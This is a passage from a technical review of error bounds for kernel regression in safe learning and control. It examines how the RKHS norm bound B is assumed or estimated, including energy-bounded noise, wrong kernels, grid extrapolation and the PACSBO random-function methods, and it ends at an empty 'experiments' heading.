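A hard limit on every single reading is sometimes more than a user can promise. Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, limit only the sum of the squared errors, Σεᵢ² ≤ E. One reading may then be far off if the others are accurate. The errors may also be correlated or share a bias. (Their general version gives the noise a kernel and a norm bound of its own, and this sum is the most common case.)

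The resulting problem has two constraints, ‖f‖² ≤ B² and Σεᵢ² ≤ E. To solve it, Lahr and colleagues first merge them into one, with a weight λ > 0:

‖f‖² + Σεᵢ²/λ ≤ B² + E/λ.

Every pair of function and noise that satisfies the two original constraints also satisfies this one, so the merged problem gives a valid, possibly too wide, interval. It has an explicit solution:

f(x) ≤ μ_λ(x) + σ_λ(x) · √(B² + E/λ - yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y).

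Here μ_λ and σ_λ are the Gaussian process posterior mean and standard deviation, computed as if the noise variance were λ. The quantity under the square root is the total budget for function and noise, minus the amount needed to explain the data. The bound follows from the same Pythagorean argument as the noise-free one, with the noise treated as part of the function.

Their main theorem states that the smallest of these upper limits over all λ equals the solution of the original problem with two constraints. A search over one number, λ, therefore replaces an optimization over all n + 1 values. The user tunes λ as a free parameter, separately for each x and for the upper and lower ends, instead of treating it as an estimate of the noise variance. Every value of λ gives a valid limit, so again the search can stop at any time.

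As λ grows without limit, the upper end becomes B·√k(x, x), which does not depend on the data. This is correct when E is so large that noise could explain any readings. At an input already sampled, the upper end can become the reading plus √E as λ shrinks to zero, which is correct when B is loose enough not to matter there.

When each error is at most b, the user can set E = n·b². In the running example, b = 0.05 gives E = 0.0225, and the interval at 0.875 for B = 2 runs from 0.27 to 1.41. This is a little wider than the convex program's interval because the weaker assumption allows a single reading to be off by 0.15. Lahr and colleagues acknowledge that Scharnhorst's program is tighter when every reading has a hard limit. They object that it must be solved to optimality to be valid, which is true of the version with the values cᵢ but not of the dual.

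Their own experiment uses random functions with a norm of exactly 1 and noise within ±0.01. It compares their interval with Abbasi-Yadkori's probabilistic band at 99% confidence, given earlier for SafeOpt. With few samples, their interval was much narrower. As the number of samples rose towards 1,000, it stopped narrowing while the probabilistic band kept shrinking. This is because independent errors with mean zero average out over many readings, but a worst-case analysis has to allow for errors that don't.

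*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) makes this its main criticism of deterministic bounds, calling them overly conservative, and derives probabilistic bounds for several kinds of noise, including bounded noise. The criticism is fair if the errors are independent. But if a sensor always reads 0.01 too high, a thousand readings contain the same error as one, and a band that has shrunk below 0.01 is wrong. An engineer can often find out which case applies by calibrating the sensor.

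In a safe-control example presented with the paper, Lahr and colleagues also report a higher success rate than with probabilistic bounds. Using only part of the data gave similar success rates in much less computing time. But unlike the convex program, their method cannot use repeated readings at the same input.

### How much depends on B

All three methods take B as given, so it matters how quickly the interval widens when B is too high. The table shows the error bound halfway between two samples of |x|, without noise and with the closed formula for b = 0.05.

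| Assumed B | Error bound, exact readings | Error bound, readings known to within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.528 (true norm) | 0.015 | 0.25 |
| 1.6 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 1.68 | 1.74 |

For B = 5, the noise-free bound is 0.353·√(25 - 2.33) = 1.68, which is more than the whole range of |x| on [-1, 1]. When B is well above the true norm, the bound grows by about 0.353 for each unit added to B.

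A user who can only justify B = 5 can compensate with more data, but bringing the bound back down to 0.46 would take about 110 equally spaced samples instead of nine.

Scharnhorst and colleagues tested the same sensitivity on a two-dimensional function from another chaotic system, the Hénon map with an added sine term. They used 100 readings on a grid, with noise of up to 1, and started from B = 1,200. Doubling B to 2,400 widened the convex program's interval from 6.2 to 8.5 on average, and the closed formula's from 11.1 to 12.4. They also tested a probabilistic band of the kind used in safe learning, whose width is nearly proportional to B. It widened from 605 to 1,205, although the function varies by only about 116 over the domain.

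One shouldn't generalize from this test, where the convex program seems to tolerate errors in B quite well, because noise accounted for much of the width. An exact method has no slack of its own to hide an error in B. In the running example, doubling the true norm raises the bound from 0.25 to 1.00 with noise, and from 0.015 to 0.93 without.

None of these papers obtained B from knowledge about a physical system. For the Hénon function, Scharnhorst and colleagues used the norm of an interpolant as a starting point. For the reactor, they estimated the norms from 400 samples and raised them "to account for possible unseen complexity". Lahr and colleagues knew the norm because they had constructed the functions. These choices are reasonable for testing a formula that takes B as given, but they do not show that a user could have found a valid B.

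### When the kernel is wrong

B bounds the norm under a particular kernel, and the kernel is usually a guess too. Most kernels have a length-scale, which sets how far apart two inputs can be before the function's values at them become nearly unrelated. Maddalena et al. and Scharnhorst et al. both chose the length-scale by fitting it to data. None of the exact calculations above allows for an error in this choice.

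Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, studied what happens to a probabilistic band when the kernel is somewhat wrong. They state that for the popular bell-shaped squared-exponential kernel, the band remains valid without any change if the user's length-scale is shorter than the correct one. The idea is that a shorter length-scale allows rougher functions, so the user's function space contains every function in the correct space.

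The idea is right, but B has to change. The paper's more general result requires that the norm not increase when one switches to the user's kernel, and shortening the length-scale can increase it. In the running example, replacing the kernel exp(-|x - x'|) with exp(-|x - x'|/0.2) raises the norm of |x| from 1.53 to 1.69, so a bound of 1.6 is no longer valid. For the squared-exponential kernel, comparing the Fourier transforms shows that multiplying B by (correct length-scale / used length-scale)^(d/2) is enough, where d is the number of inputs. If the correct length-scale is 0.5 and the used one is 0.2, this factor is 1.6 with one input and 98 with ten.

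In their experiments with one input, norm 2 and these two length-scales, the band still contained the function in every repetition, so it was evidently wide enough to make up for the missing factor.

The opposite mistake, assuming too long a length-scale, is more dangerous. They generated 50 functions with a length-scale of 0.2, used 0.5 in the regression, and repeated the learning 10,000 times per function. The band failed more often than permitted on 6 of the 50 functions when the permitted failure rate was 1%, and on 13 when it was 0.01%. When they generated the functions in a more common way, as random sums of kernels, they found no function with excessive failures. Testing only functions of that kind would therefore have made the wrong kernel seem harmless.

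For this case they prove a band that holds even when the kernel is wrong. It requires a number ε̃ such that the user's kernel and the correct one differ by at most ε̃ for every pair of inputs. Three changes widen the band. The calculation of β uses a noise variance of λ + Nε̃ instead of λ, where N is the number of samples. The posterior standard deviation increases. An extra term, proportional to the size of the readings, gives the band some width even where the posterior standard deviation is zero.

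In their test, this band contained every function in every repetition, but its average width was about 95. A function of norm 2 stays between -2 and 2 under this kernel, because |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖·√k(x, x), so the band was more than twenty times wider than an interval that requires no data. The two kernels differ by up to 0.59, which with 50 samples adds almost 30 to the noise variance. The theorem may be useful when the kernels are nearly identical, but the band is too wide to be useful when the length-scale is wrong by a factor of 2.5.

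The theorem still needs B, now as a bound on the norm of f under the correct kernel. A function belongs to many RKHSs, so "correct" only means that some kernel within ε̃ of the user's gives f a norm of at most B. This assumption is weaker than the original because it allows a choice of kernels. But the user now has to justify both B and ε̃, and neither comes from the data.

### An exact answer from an unjustified number

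The obvious objection is that if the norm bound B is a guess, even the best possible conclusion drawn from it is unjustified. Wenzel and colleagues state that the heuristics people use to choose B invalidate all the safety guarantees. Lahr and colleagues don't really dispute this. They list the need for a correct value of B among the known limitations of such methods, note that users typically estimate it from data, and leave the effect of a wrong value to further research.

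Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe argue that an explicit assumption at least gives other people something to check. They object to the common practice of replacing the computed β with a constant such as 2, because they see no principled way to derive such a constant from properties of the real system. Each ingredient of the theorem, in contrast, has a clear meaning. Engineers can debate the value of B and can use measurements to prove it too small.

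An exact formula also lets the user compute how large B can be before the certificate fails. The running example has nine exact readings and a safety threshold of 0.2. At x = 0.875, the lower end of the interval stays above 0.2 as long as B is at most 2.43, about 59% above the true norm. So any function that passes through the nine samples and is unsafe at 0.875 must have a norm above 2.43. This conclusion depends on the kernel and on the readings being exact, but not on any assumed value of B. The formula can't determine whether a norm above 2.43 is plausible for this machine, so the engineer still has to judge that.

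## Estimating the norm from dense, noise-free samples

The squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolant of |x| is 2.3130 with 3 equally spaced samples, 2.3269 with 5 and 2.3316 with 9. The first refinement adds 0.0139 and the second adds 0.0047, about a third as much. If each further refinement also adds about a third of the one before, the remaining refinements add only 0.0025 in total, and the squared norm of |x| must be close to 2.334, compared with the true value of 2.3333.

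For any function in the RKHS, the interpolant's norm rises to the function's true norm as the samples fill the domain, so extrapolating this growth may give an estimate of the true norm. This requires samples dense enough to show a trend and accurate enough that the trend reflects the function rather than the noise.

### A first formula

Wenzel and colleagues trace the idea to *Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (Hashimoto, Saoud and colleagues, 2020), which is about learning the unmodelled part of a system's dynamics while keeping the system safe. They add that the paper presents the idea without a systematic method. The preprint takes the norm bound as given, so their attribution depends on the journal version.

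*Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees* (Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues, 2023) introduced a formula for estimating the norm. Model predictive control (MPC) chooses each control input by solving an optimization problem over a future time horizon. Solving it at every step can take too long for a fast-moving machine, so engineers compute many solutions beforehand and fit a function that is quick to evaluate. Here f(x) is the input that the MPC would choose in state x. If the MPC's safety and stability guarantees hold under input errors up to some ε, they also hold for the fitted function as long as it never differs from f by more than ε. The noise-free error bound can show that the difference stays within ε, but it requires a value for B.

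Their algorithm, ALKIA-X, divides the domain into cubes and handles each one separately. On each cube it

1. computes the interpolant's norm on two grids, with 5 and 9 samples per side in their experiments;
2. extrapolates from these two numbers to a value for B;
3. computes how fine the grid must be for P(x)·B to stay below ε, and splits the cube if that grid would be too large.

For the second step, they assume that with N samples per side the norm follows the curve Γ·exp(-a/N). Two grids determine both unknowns, and the limit is

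Γ = n₅ · (n₉/n₅)^2.25,

where n₅ and n₉ are the two norms. (ALKIA-X first adds a small margin, proportional to ε, to each.) For |x| the norms are 1.5254 and 1.5270, and without the margin the formula gives 1.529, just above the true 1.528.

Tokmak and colleagues chose this curve because it matched the norms they saw in an example. When N is large, exp(-a/N) is nearly 1 - a/N, so they in effect assume that the missing part of the norm shrinks in proportion to the spacing of the samples. After the second grid, the formula adds about 1.25 times the last increase. If the missing part shrinks like the spacing to the power β, the right amount to add is 1/(2^β - 1) times the last increase. The formula therefore adds enough if β is above roughly 0.85, but too little if convergence is slower.

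Tokmak and colleagues call the extrapolation "only a heuristic" that may sometimes fail. But their proof assumes that the extrapolated value is a true upper bound, so the guarantees in the paper's title depend on that assumption. They contrast their deterministic guarantee with an earlier neural-network controller that needed statistical validation, but this contrast holds only when the extrapolation succeeds.

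The main test is a simulated chemical reactor with two states and one input, a coolant flow between 0 and 2. With ε = 0.0051, ALKIA-X used 1.56 million solutions of the optimization problem and took about ten hours. The controller takes 44 microseconds per evaluation, compared with 3,000 for the neural network. On a grid of 90,000 states, the largest error was 0.00246, about half the tolerance. This is good evidence that the fast controller is accurate, but the test grid had far fewer points than the sampling and would probably miss any feature that the sampling missed. ALKIA-X divided the domain into 1,996 pieces, and the guarantee holds only if the norm estimate is valid on every piece where the controller is to operate.

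A second test, on a plasma device with three states, provides less information about the norm. It had a memory limit but no accuracy tolerance to meet, so the accuracy was whatever that limit allowed.

### Extra smoothness and the rate of convergence

The formula's weak point is that it assumes the shape of the curve. Wenzel and colleagues replace this assumption with a theorem on how fast the missing part of the norm shrinks to zero. The rate depends on how much smoother the function is than the RKHS requires.

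They measure this extra smoothness with power spaces. In the Mercer series given earlier, the squared norm is Σ cⱼ²/λⱼ, where cⱼ is the function's coefficient for the j-th basis function and λⱼ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The power space of order ϑ contains the functions for which

Σ cⱼ² / λⱼ^ϑ

is finite. With ϑ = 1 this is the RKHS itself. With ϑ above 1 the division magnifies the far terms more strongly, so fewer functions qualify, and those that do are smoother.

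The theorem covers kernels whose RKHS coincides with a Sobolev space of some order τ, roughly the number of derivatives that must have a finite integral of squares. (In one dimension the exponential kernel has τ = 1.) Let Δ be the fill distance, the largest distance from any point of the domain to its nearest sample. For ϑ between 1 and 2, a function belongs to every power space of order below ϑ exactly when, for every ϑ' < ϑ, there is a constant C such that

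‖f - s‖ ≤ C · Δ^((ϑ'-1)τ)

for all sets of samples.

A sketch in one dimension shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose the interpolant recovers frequencies up to about 1/Δ and misses the rest. The eigenvalue at frequency j is roughly j^(-2τ), so the missing part of the squared norm is

Σ cⱼ² j^(2τ) = Σ cⱼ² j^(2τϑ) · j^(-2τ(ϑ-1)) ≤ Δ^(2τ(ϑ-1)) · Σ cⱼ² j^(2τϑ),

with all sums over j > 1/Δ. The last sum is finite if the function has power-space smoothness ϑ. An interpolant is not a frequency filter, so the real proof takes more work, but the exponent is the same.

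Approximation theorists call this faster convergence superconvergence. Without extra smoothness, at ϑ = 1, the exponent is zero. The interpolant's norm still converges to the true norm, but the convergence can be arbitrarily slow, so there is no rate to use for extrapolation. Beyond ϑ = 2, extra smoothness no longer speeds up convergence.

For some kernels, a function must satisfy conditions at the edges of the domain, as well as being smooth inside it, to reach the fastest rate. For the exponential kernel on [-1, 1], reaching ϑ = 2 requires f'(1) = -f(1) and f'(-1) = f(-1). The function (x² - 1)² satisfies both, since it and its slope are zero at the end points. Most functions do not, and for these Wenzel and colleagues expect ‖f - s‖ to shrink like Δ^0.5, and its square like Δ. Tokmak's curve is based on this rate, so the theory gives the older heuristic some support.

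### The two algorithms

Algorithm 1 starts from the orthogonality of s and f - s, which gives ‖s‖² = ‖f‖² - ‖f - s‖². If the last term behaves like a power of Δ, then

‖s‖² ≈ c - c'Δ^β.

The user computes ‖s‖² on several increasingly dense grids, fits c, c' and β by least squares, and estimates the norm as √c. Because the exponent is fitted to the data, the user doesn't need to know ϑ, only that it exceeds 1.

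The calculation for |x| at the start of this section was Algorithm 1 with three grids. Three values determine the three unknowns exactly, giving β = 1.55 and √c = 1.5278, compared with a true norm of 1.5275. With this estimate, the noise-free error bound for the nine samples permits an error of 0.017 halfway between samples, compared with 0.015 for the true norm and 0.46 for the cautious guess B = 2. Extrapolation is appealing because it can give a much tighter bound than a cautious guess with little extra work. But the quantity under the root in the error bound, B² - ‖s‖², is now just the part that the extrapolation added, so the width of the interval depends entirely on the extrapolation.

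Algorithm 2 is meant to give an upper bound. Its grids are nested, each containing the one before, so successive changes in the interpolant are orthogonal and

‖f‖² = ‖s₀‖² + ‖s₁ - s₀‖² + ‖s₂ - s₁‖² + …,

where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the interpolants on the successive grids. By the theorem and the triangle inequality, the norm of each change is at most 2CΔ^((ϑ'-1)τ), with Δ taken from the coarser of the two grids. If the fill distance shrinks by a constant factor each time, the squares of these limits form a geometric series with a known sum. The user fits a power of Δ to the changes already observed, sums the series and adds ‖s₀‖².

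If 2C were known, this sum would be an upper bound, with some slack from the factor of 2. But the algorithm fits the whole product 2C to the observed changes, and the fitted curve passes through the middle of those changes rather than above them, which removes the slack. The sum is therefore a best guess at the remaining changes and can be too low or too high. For the three grids of |x|, Algorithm 2 gives exactly the same number as Algorithm 1, 1.5278. In Wenzel and colleagues' experiments, Algorithm 2 usually gives a slightly larger number because the fitted decay is usually slightly slower.

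### Tests against known norms

Wenzel and colleagues tested both algorithms on six functions of one variable and three of two variables, with up to 513 samples in one dimension and 81² = 6,561 in two. They used the three kernels from their list of exact norms, here called Matérn 0 (the exponential kernel), Matérn 1 and Matérn 2. That list gives the true norms for the functions of one variable.

| Function | Kernel | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | True norm |
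|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | Matérn 0 | 1.52753 | 1.52757 | 1.52752 |
| (x² - 1)² | Matérn 0 | 1.27491 | 1.27497 | 1.27491 |
| (x² - 1)² | Matérn 2 | 7.30864 | 7.31385 | 7.30122 |
| sin(2πx) | Matérn 0 | 4.49859 | 4.49873 | 4.49880 |
| sin(2πx) | Matérn 1 | 21.18989 | 21.28833 | 21.19207 |
| sin(2πx) | Matérn 2 | 64.73353 | 65.03068 | 64.68946 |

The estimates are remarkably accurate. Over all sixteen cases with a finite known norm, the largest error of Algorithm 2 is about 0.5%. The fitted exponents also agree with the theory. For (x² - 1)² with Matérn 0, which satisfies the edge conditions, Algorithm 1 found β = 2.13 where the theorem predicts 2. For most of the other functions it found values near 1. (One of these is x², for which β would be 2 if the samples included the end points, so the grids evidently left them out.)

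Algorithm 2 did not always give an upper bound on the true norm, although Wenzel and colleagues write that it did. Their table lists an estimate of 4.49873 for sin(2πx) with Matérn 0, where the squared norm is ½ + 2π² and the norm is therefore 4.49880. The shortfall is less than 0.002% and would hardly matter in practice. Multiplying every estimate by 1.001 would have put both algorithms' estimates above the true norm in all sixteen cases. But the shortfall confirms that Algorithm 2 does not guarantee an upper bound, so a user who needs a margin has to add one.

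The test is weaker for the functions of two variables, because nobody has calculated their true norms. The two algorithms' estimates agree to within 3%, but this is not independent evidence that they are accurate, because both algorithms extrapolate from the same sequence of norms.

### The reactor controller again

Wenzel and colleagues then returned to the reactor of Tokmak and colleagues. The control law did not look very smooth, so they used the Matérn 0 kernel with a length-scale of 0.2. Algorithm 1 estimated the norm at 45.96. To check this estimate, they fitted an interpolant to 50 random states and compared its error with 45.96·P(x) on a grid of 100² states. The error did not exceed this value at any grid point, which they took as a sign that the estimate is reliable.

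The check was much too lenient to show that. With 50 samples on a domain 0.4 wide, P(x) is roughly 0.35 midway between samples, so the bound permits an error of about 16, while the coolant flow only ranges from 0 to 2. Almost any interpolant would have passed, and very probably so would an estimate of 10. They also tested Algorithm 1 here, although the application needs an upper bound.

The estimate would also be of little use for the original purpose. A uniform grid would need on the order of 10¹⁶ samples to bring 45.96·P(x) below the tolerance of 0.0051 everywhere. ALKIA-X needed 1.56 million because it used a smoother kernel and a separate norm for each small cube. Wenzel and colleagues recommend the same division into cubes for practical use, and their algorithms can run on each cube unchanged.

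More fundamentally, this control law may not have a finite norm at all. Controllers with limited inputs often have a crease where the input reaches its limit, and Tokmak and colleagues describe large regions where this one is almost constant. In one dimension, a function with a crease, such as |x|, can still have a finite norm under the exponential kernel. In two dimensions, the kernel's Sobolev order rises to 1.5, but a function with a crease along a curve belongs only to Sobolev spaces of order below 1.5, so its norm is infinite.

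Wenzel and colleagues reply to such worries that the interpolant's norm grows without limit when a function lies outside the space, and that this is easy to detect. That is true for a sudden jump, but for a crease in two dimensions the growth is very slow, with each halving of the grid spacing adding about the same amount to the squared norm. On a handful of grids, the norm can seem about to level off, especially while the smooth parts of the function are still adding to it. A fitted exponent close to zero would be a warning sign, but Wenzel and colleagues report no exponent for the controller.

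### What a finite grid can miss

The theorem is about the limit as Δ goes to zero, but the fit uses a few grids with Δ well above zero. Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge this and call their algorithms "to some extent heuristic, though still theoretically grounded". They compare their approach to the normal approximation in statistics, which applies a limit theorem to finite samples.

The tent between two samples is enough to make the fit fail. Adding it to |x| raises the true norm to 2.21 but changes none of the nine measurements, so both algorithms still return 1.5278. The theorem doesn't exclude such a function. The tent's kinks are no worse than the kink of |x|, so the two functions have the same power-space smoothness and the same asymptotic rate of convergence. They differ in the constant C and in how dense the grid must be before the rate becomes visible, neither of which the theorem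 quantifies.

Even 513 equally spaced samples of |x| cannot rule out a bump half a unit high between samples, which would raise the norm from 1.5 to about 11. An engineer may have excellent reasons to think that no such bump exists, but the estimate is then justified by those reasons rather than by the fit.

One can write down a version of the argument that holds for finite samples, and it shows what is missing. Take the exponential kernel on [-1, 1], with samples at both end points and a spacing of 0.25. Suppose the user knows that |f - f''| is at most M everywhere between samples. Solving for the interpolation error on each gap gives

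‖f‖² ≤ ‖s‖² + M² · 0.25² / 12.

For |x|, M = 1 is correct because the only kink lies on a sample. This gives a rigorous bound of 1.529 without extrapolation. But M limits the function's curvature, and the samples cannot confirm it any more than they can confirm B. With the tent added, no finite M exists. Finite-sample versions of the normal approximation in statistics similarly require a bound on a higher moment of the distribution.

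The estimate therefore rests on two assumptions. The first is that the function is smoother than the RKHS requires, which the user can often arrange by choosing a rougher kernel, although this widens the error bounds. The second is that the grids are already dense enough to show the final trend. The estimate relies mostly on this second assumption, and whether it holds depends on the unknown function.

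When samples are noisy, the interpolant's norm keeps growing as they get denser, so there is no limit to extrapolate to. Wenzel and colleagues leave noisy and restricted sampling to future work. They also consider only low dimensions, since a grid with 81 samples per side has about 6,600 samples in two dimensions, 530,000 in three and 280 billion in six. The method does not cover the Gaussian kernel, which is very common in safe learning. Its RKHS is so small that one can seldom tell whether a function has the extra smoothness, and nobody has yet proved an equally sharp link between smoothness and convergence for it.

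### A known controller and an unknown machine

These requirements suit the approximation of an existing controller quite well. The function to be learned is the solution of an optimization problem that the engineer wrote down. A computer can solve it for any state, including states that would damage the real reactor, and the only noise comes from the solver's tolerance. For states where the problem has no solution, Tokmak and colleagues relax the constraints so that the solver still returns a value. If the fitted exponent looks odd, the engineer can run a denser grid overnight. The engineer can also compare the fast approximation with the slow original at millions of new states before running either on the reactor, which gives a fair chance of catching a bad norm estimate before it does harm.

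Tuning the pendulum's controller, however, yields only a few noisy readings, and a safe algorithm never samples the unsafe part of the domain. The fill distance therefore stops shrinking, and the theorem no longer applies to the domain as a whole.

Estimating the norm from the safe region alone gives the wrong value, because a certificate for new inputs depends on how the function behaves where the safe algorithm has not yet sampled. Suppose an algorithm searches |x| from the right with a threshold of 0.2, and samples the interval from 0.25 to 1 arbitrarily densely and without noise. The norm of |x| is 1.03 on this interval, which either estimation algorithm could recover almost perfectly, but 1.53 on the whole domain. With B = 1.03, the error bound would place f(0) at 0.195 with almost no room for error, while the true value is 0. The smallest-norm continuation levels off to the left of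 0.25, and the samples don't show that the function keeps falling there.

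## Estimating the norm during exploration with random functions

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) estimates a norm bound B from the few noisy readings of a safe search. The algorithm generates many functions that fit the readings and take random values in the untried part of the domain, computes the norm of each, and derives B from these norms. The successor that Tokmak and colleagues used on the pendulum keeps this idea, changes the statistics and adds a proof of safety. Both algorithms are versions of SafeOpt that recompute B after every experiment.

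### From random functions to a bound

At iteration t, the successor

1. generates m random functions, each a sum of J kernels, of which the first t are centred on the inputs already tested and the rest on random inputs, with random coefficients between -A and A;
2. sets the coefficients of the first t kernels so that each function passes through the readings, after subtracting a random noise value from each reading;
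3. computes the norm of each function with the formula for finite sums;
4. sorts the norms, discards the r largest and takes the next one as B_t.

It discards some norms because a few random functions may be outliers that would make B_t far too cautious. The number r is the largest one that satisfies

Σᵢ₌₀ʳ (m choose i) · γⁱ · (1 - γ)^(m-i) ≤ κ.

Here γ is the permitted probability that B_t is below the true norm, and κ is the permitted probability of drawing an unlucky sample of m random functions. Tokmak and colleagues use m = 1000, γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01. The sum is 0.0099 for r = 78 and 0.0133 for r = 79, so 78 is the largest r that keeps the sum below κ, and B_t is the 922nd smallest of the 1,000 norms.

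To see where the condition comes from, let q be the value that a random norm exceeds with probability 0.1. About 100 of the 1,000 norms should exceed q. B_t is below q only if at most 78 of them do, and the sum above is the probability of that event. Tokmak and colleagues take the condition from the scenario approach, a method from control engineering that turns a bound satisfied by many random samples into a probabilistic guarantee for a further draw from the same distribution. Here, the further draw is the norm of the unknown function. If that norm is indeed a draw from the same distribution, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 norms, so it exceeds B_t with probability 79/1001, or about 7.9%.

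For exact readings, one can work out what the random norms depend on. Each random function ρ is the minimum-norm interpolant s plus a remainder that is zero at every sample, so the squared norms add up. Averaging over the random coefficients gives

average of ‖ρ‖² = ‖s‖² + (J - t) · (A²/3) · (average of P² over the domain).

For the nine samples of |x|, the average of P² is 0.083. Tokmak and colleagues use J = 500 and A = 1 for a domain rescaled to width 1. With these values, the average squared norm is 2.3 + 13.6 = 15.9, so a typical random function has a norm of about 4, and B_t is about 4.7, three times the true norm.

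The measured values affect this average only through ‖s‖, the lower bound that samples always provide. The amount added to ‖s‖ depends on the sample locations and on J and A, which the user chooses. The table shows the effect of A.

| Random coefficients between | B_t after nine samples of \|x\| | Error bound halfway between samples |
|---|---|---|
| -0.1 and 0.1 | 1.59 | 0.16 |
| -0.3 and 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.48 |
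| -1 and 1 | 4.7 | 1.6 |

The readings are the same in all three rows, so they can't be used to choose among the rows. The value in the first row is excellent for |x| but too low for |x| with the tent added between two samples, a function that produces the same readings and has a norm of 2.21.

As samples become denser, P shrinks and the random norms approach ‖s‖. Tokmak and colleagues show this tightening in several plots and regard it as support for their design. But it would also happen with the tent, as long as no sample landed on it.

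The method has a clear advantage over extrapolating from the explored region, because its random functions also vary outside that region. Suppose the search of |x| from the right has only four samples, at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With A = 1, the random functions then have a typical norm of about 8.5, compared with 1.03 for |x| on the explored part. The larger estimate errs on the safe side, but it could easily stop the search.

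### From an average to a rank

PACSBO uses the average of the random norms instead of a high rank. It requires

B ≥ average norm + (largest possible norm - smallest possible norm) · √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

The second term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of random numbers can be from their expected value. With 5,000 random functions and δ = 0.1, this term is 1.7% of the range of possible norms. For a function of norm 1, the thresholds were 5.71 with 5 samples, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50.

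For this threshold to be a valid bound, the expected random norm must be at least as large as the true one. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann assume this, but say it can fail with a very large true norm, few samples and a value of A that is too small. The assumption differs from treating the unknown function as another random draw, because such a draw would often have an above-average norm. Hoeffding's term would not cover that, since it only allows for the limited number of random functions. The successor deals with this problem by using a high rank, and Tokmak and colleagues also found that this gave much tighter estimates than Hoeffding's inequality.

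Both algorithms include a neural network that predicts the norm from two sequences: the norm of the Gaussian process posterior mean after each experiment, and a measure of how densely the domain has been sampled. In PACSBO, the network supplies the first guess for B. If the guess stays below the threshold even with the maximum number of random functions, PACSBO multiplies it by a safety factor.

In the successor, the network can only raise B_t. If its prediction is above the 922nd norm, the algorithm discards fewer norms. If the prediction is above all 1,000, the prediction becomes B_t. The guarantee doesn't depend on the network being accurate. The network also saves time, because the algorithm uses its prediction alone to compare candidates and generates random functions only before an experiment.

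One PACSBO test shows how much the network can matter. The function had a norm of 2, but the random functions had 100 kernels and A = 0.04, so their typical norm was only 0.23 before any data. PACSBO still stayed safe, while SafeOpt with B = 0.4 did not. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann explain that an accurate network can still give a reasonable estimate in such a case, though the statistical guarantee then means little.

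### Local norms

A function can be smooth in one part of its domain and rough in another. In an example from Tokmak and colleagues, a function's norm is 0.15 on the left part of the domain, 10.13 in the middle and 0.16 on the right. A search that stays on the left does not need a bound above 10.

They expect the roughest behaviour in the unsafe part of the domain, and give the system x_{k+1} = a·x_k as an example. The state slowly returns to zero when a = 0.9999 and grows without limit when a = 1.0001. A score that measures the distance from zero therefore changes abruptly at a = 1, which makes the norm large there.

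PACSBO estimates three norms: one for the smallest convex region that contains the samples, one for a region 10% larger, and one for the whole domain. This works poorly if the first samples are at opposite ends of the domain, because the smallest region is then the whole domain. Its successor instead places several cubes of increasing width around every sample. It estimates a norm for each cube, finds the most uncertain candidate in each, and tests the most uncertain of these.

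The cubes also help with high-dimensional problems. With six parameters and eight grid points per parameter, a grid over the whole domain has 262,144 points and a spacing of 0.14. That is larger than the kernel's length-scale of 0.1, so SafeOpt can hardly certify a neighbouring point. With the same number of points, a grid over a cube of width 0.05 has a spacing of 0.007.

Every cube also needs its own valid bound. With three cubes per sample, 30 experiments give 91 domains, including the whole domain. The paper shows that the guarantee applies to each cube separately if the assumptions hold there, but gives no upper limit on the probability that at least one of the 91 bounds is too low. The algorithm moves between cubes during a run, so a guarantee for a single cube does not cover the whole run.

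### The safety theorem and the step to all iterations

According to the main theorem, all experiments in a run are safe with probability at least (1 - γ)(1 - δ), with confidence at least 1 - κ. As before, δ is the permitted probability that the noise breaks the error band. With γ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and κ = 0.01, the probability bound is 0.9 · 0.99 = 0.891 and the confidence is 0.99. The product treats the two kinds of failure as independent, but this hardly matters, since adding their probabilities instead would give a bound of 1 - 0.11 = 0.89.

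A user with these settings accepts a chance of about 11% that a run includes an unsafe experiment, and almost all of this risk comes from the norm estimate. The successor also uses the estimate for more than SafeOpt uses B. It has no Lipschitz constant and instead extends the safe set with the inequality |f(x) - f(x')| ≤ B_t · d(x, x'), so a B_t that is too low makes both the band and the extension too optimistic.

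The condition that fixes r applies to one iteration. To get from there to the theorem, which covers a whole run, the proof relies on how B_t changes over time, and the paper gives two different rules for this. Algorithm 3, as printed, keeps the larger of the new estimate and the previous one. Since it starts from B₀ = ∞, B_t would stay infinite and no new input could ever join the safe set. The proofs keep the smaller of the two, which is evidently the intended rule.

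With the smaller value, B_t never increases, so the proof concludes that the sequence is a supermartingale, a random process whose expected next value is never above its current one. It then applies the one-iteration theorem at the first iteration where B_t is below the true norm. Proofs about noise often use this kind of argument, which works there because their basic inequality also holds at random stopping times. The one-iteration theorem, however, holds only for an iteration fixed in advance. At the first failure, B_t is below the true norm by definition, so the theorem cannot limit the probability of that event. The supermartingale property doesn't help, because a sequence that never increases can still fall below the true norm.

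Keeping the smaller value makes the problem worse because one low estimate then lasts for the rest of the run. For |x| with the tent and random coefficients between -0.1 and 0.1, the estimate after nine samples is 1.59. A tenth sample at 0.625 falls on the tent and raises the lower bound on the norm to 2.09. Every new random function fits all ten readings, so the new estimate is also above 2.09. The update rule discards it and keeps 1.59, even though the norm must be at least 2.09.

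Keeping the larger value at each iteration, starting from a finite one, would give a valid guarantee for the whole run, because B_t could fail only if the first estimate did. But the bound would never become tighter. A better repair is to use the newest estimate each time and divide the permitted probabilities among the iterations. With 30 experiments, each iteration gets a failure probability of 1/300 and a confidence of 1 - 1/3000. About 2,400 random functions per iteration are enough if the algorithm discards none of them. In the running example with A = 1, the estimate would rise from 4.7 to about 6. Tokmak and colleagues report that the random functions add little to the total computing time, so the main drawback of this repair would be a more cautious search.

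### The experiments

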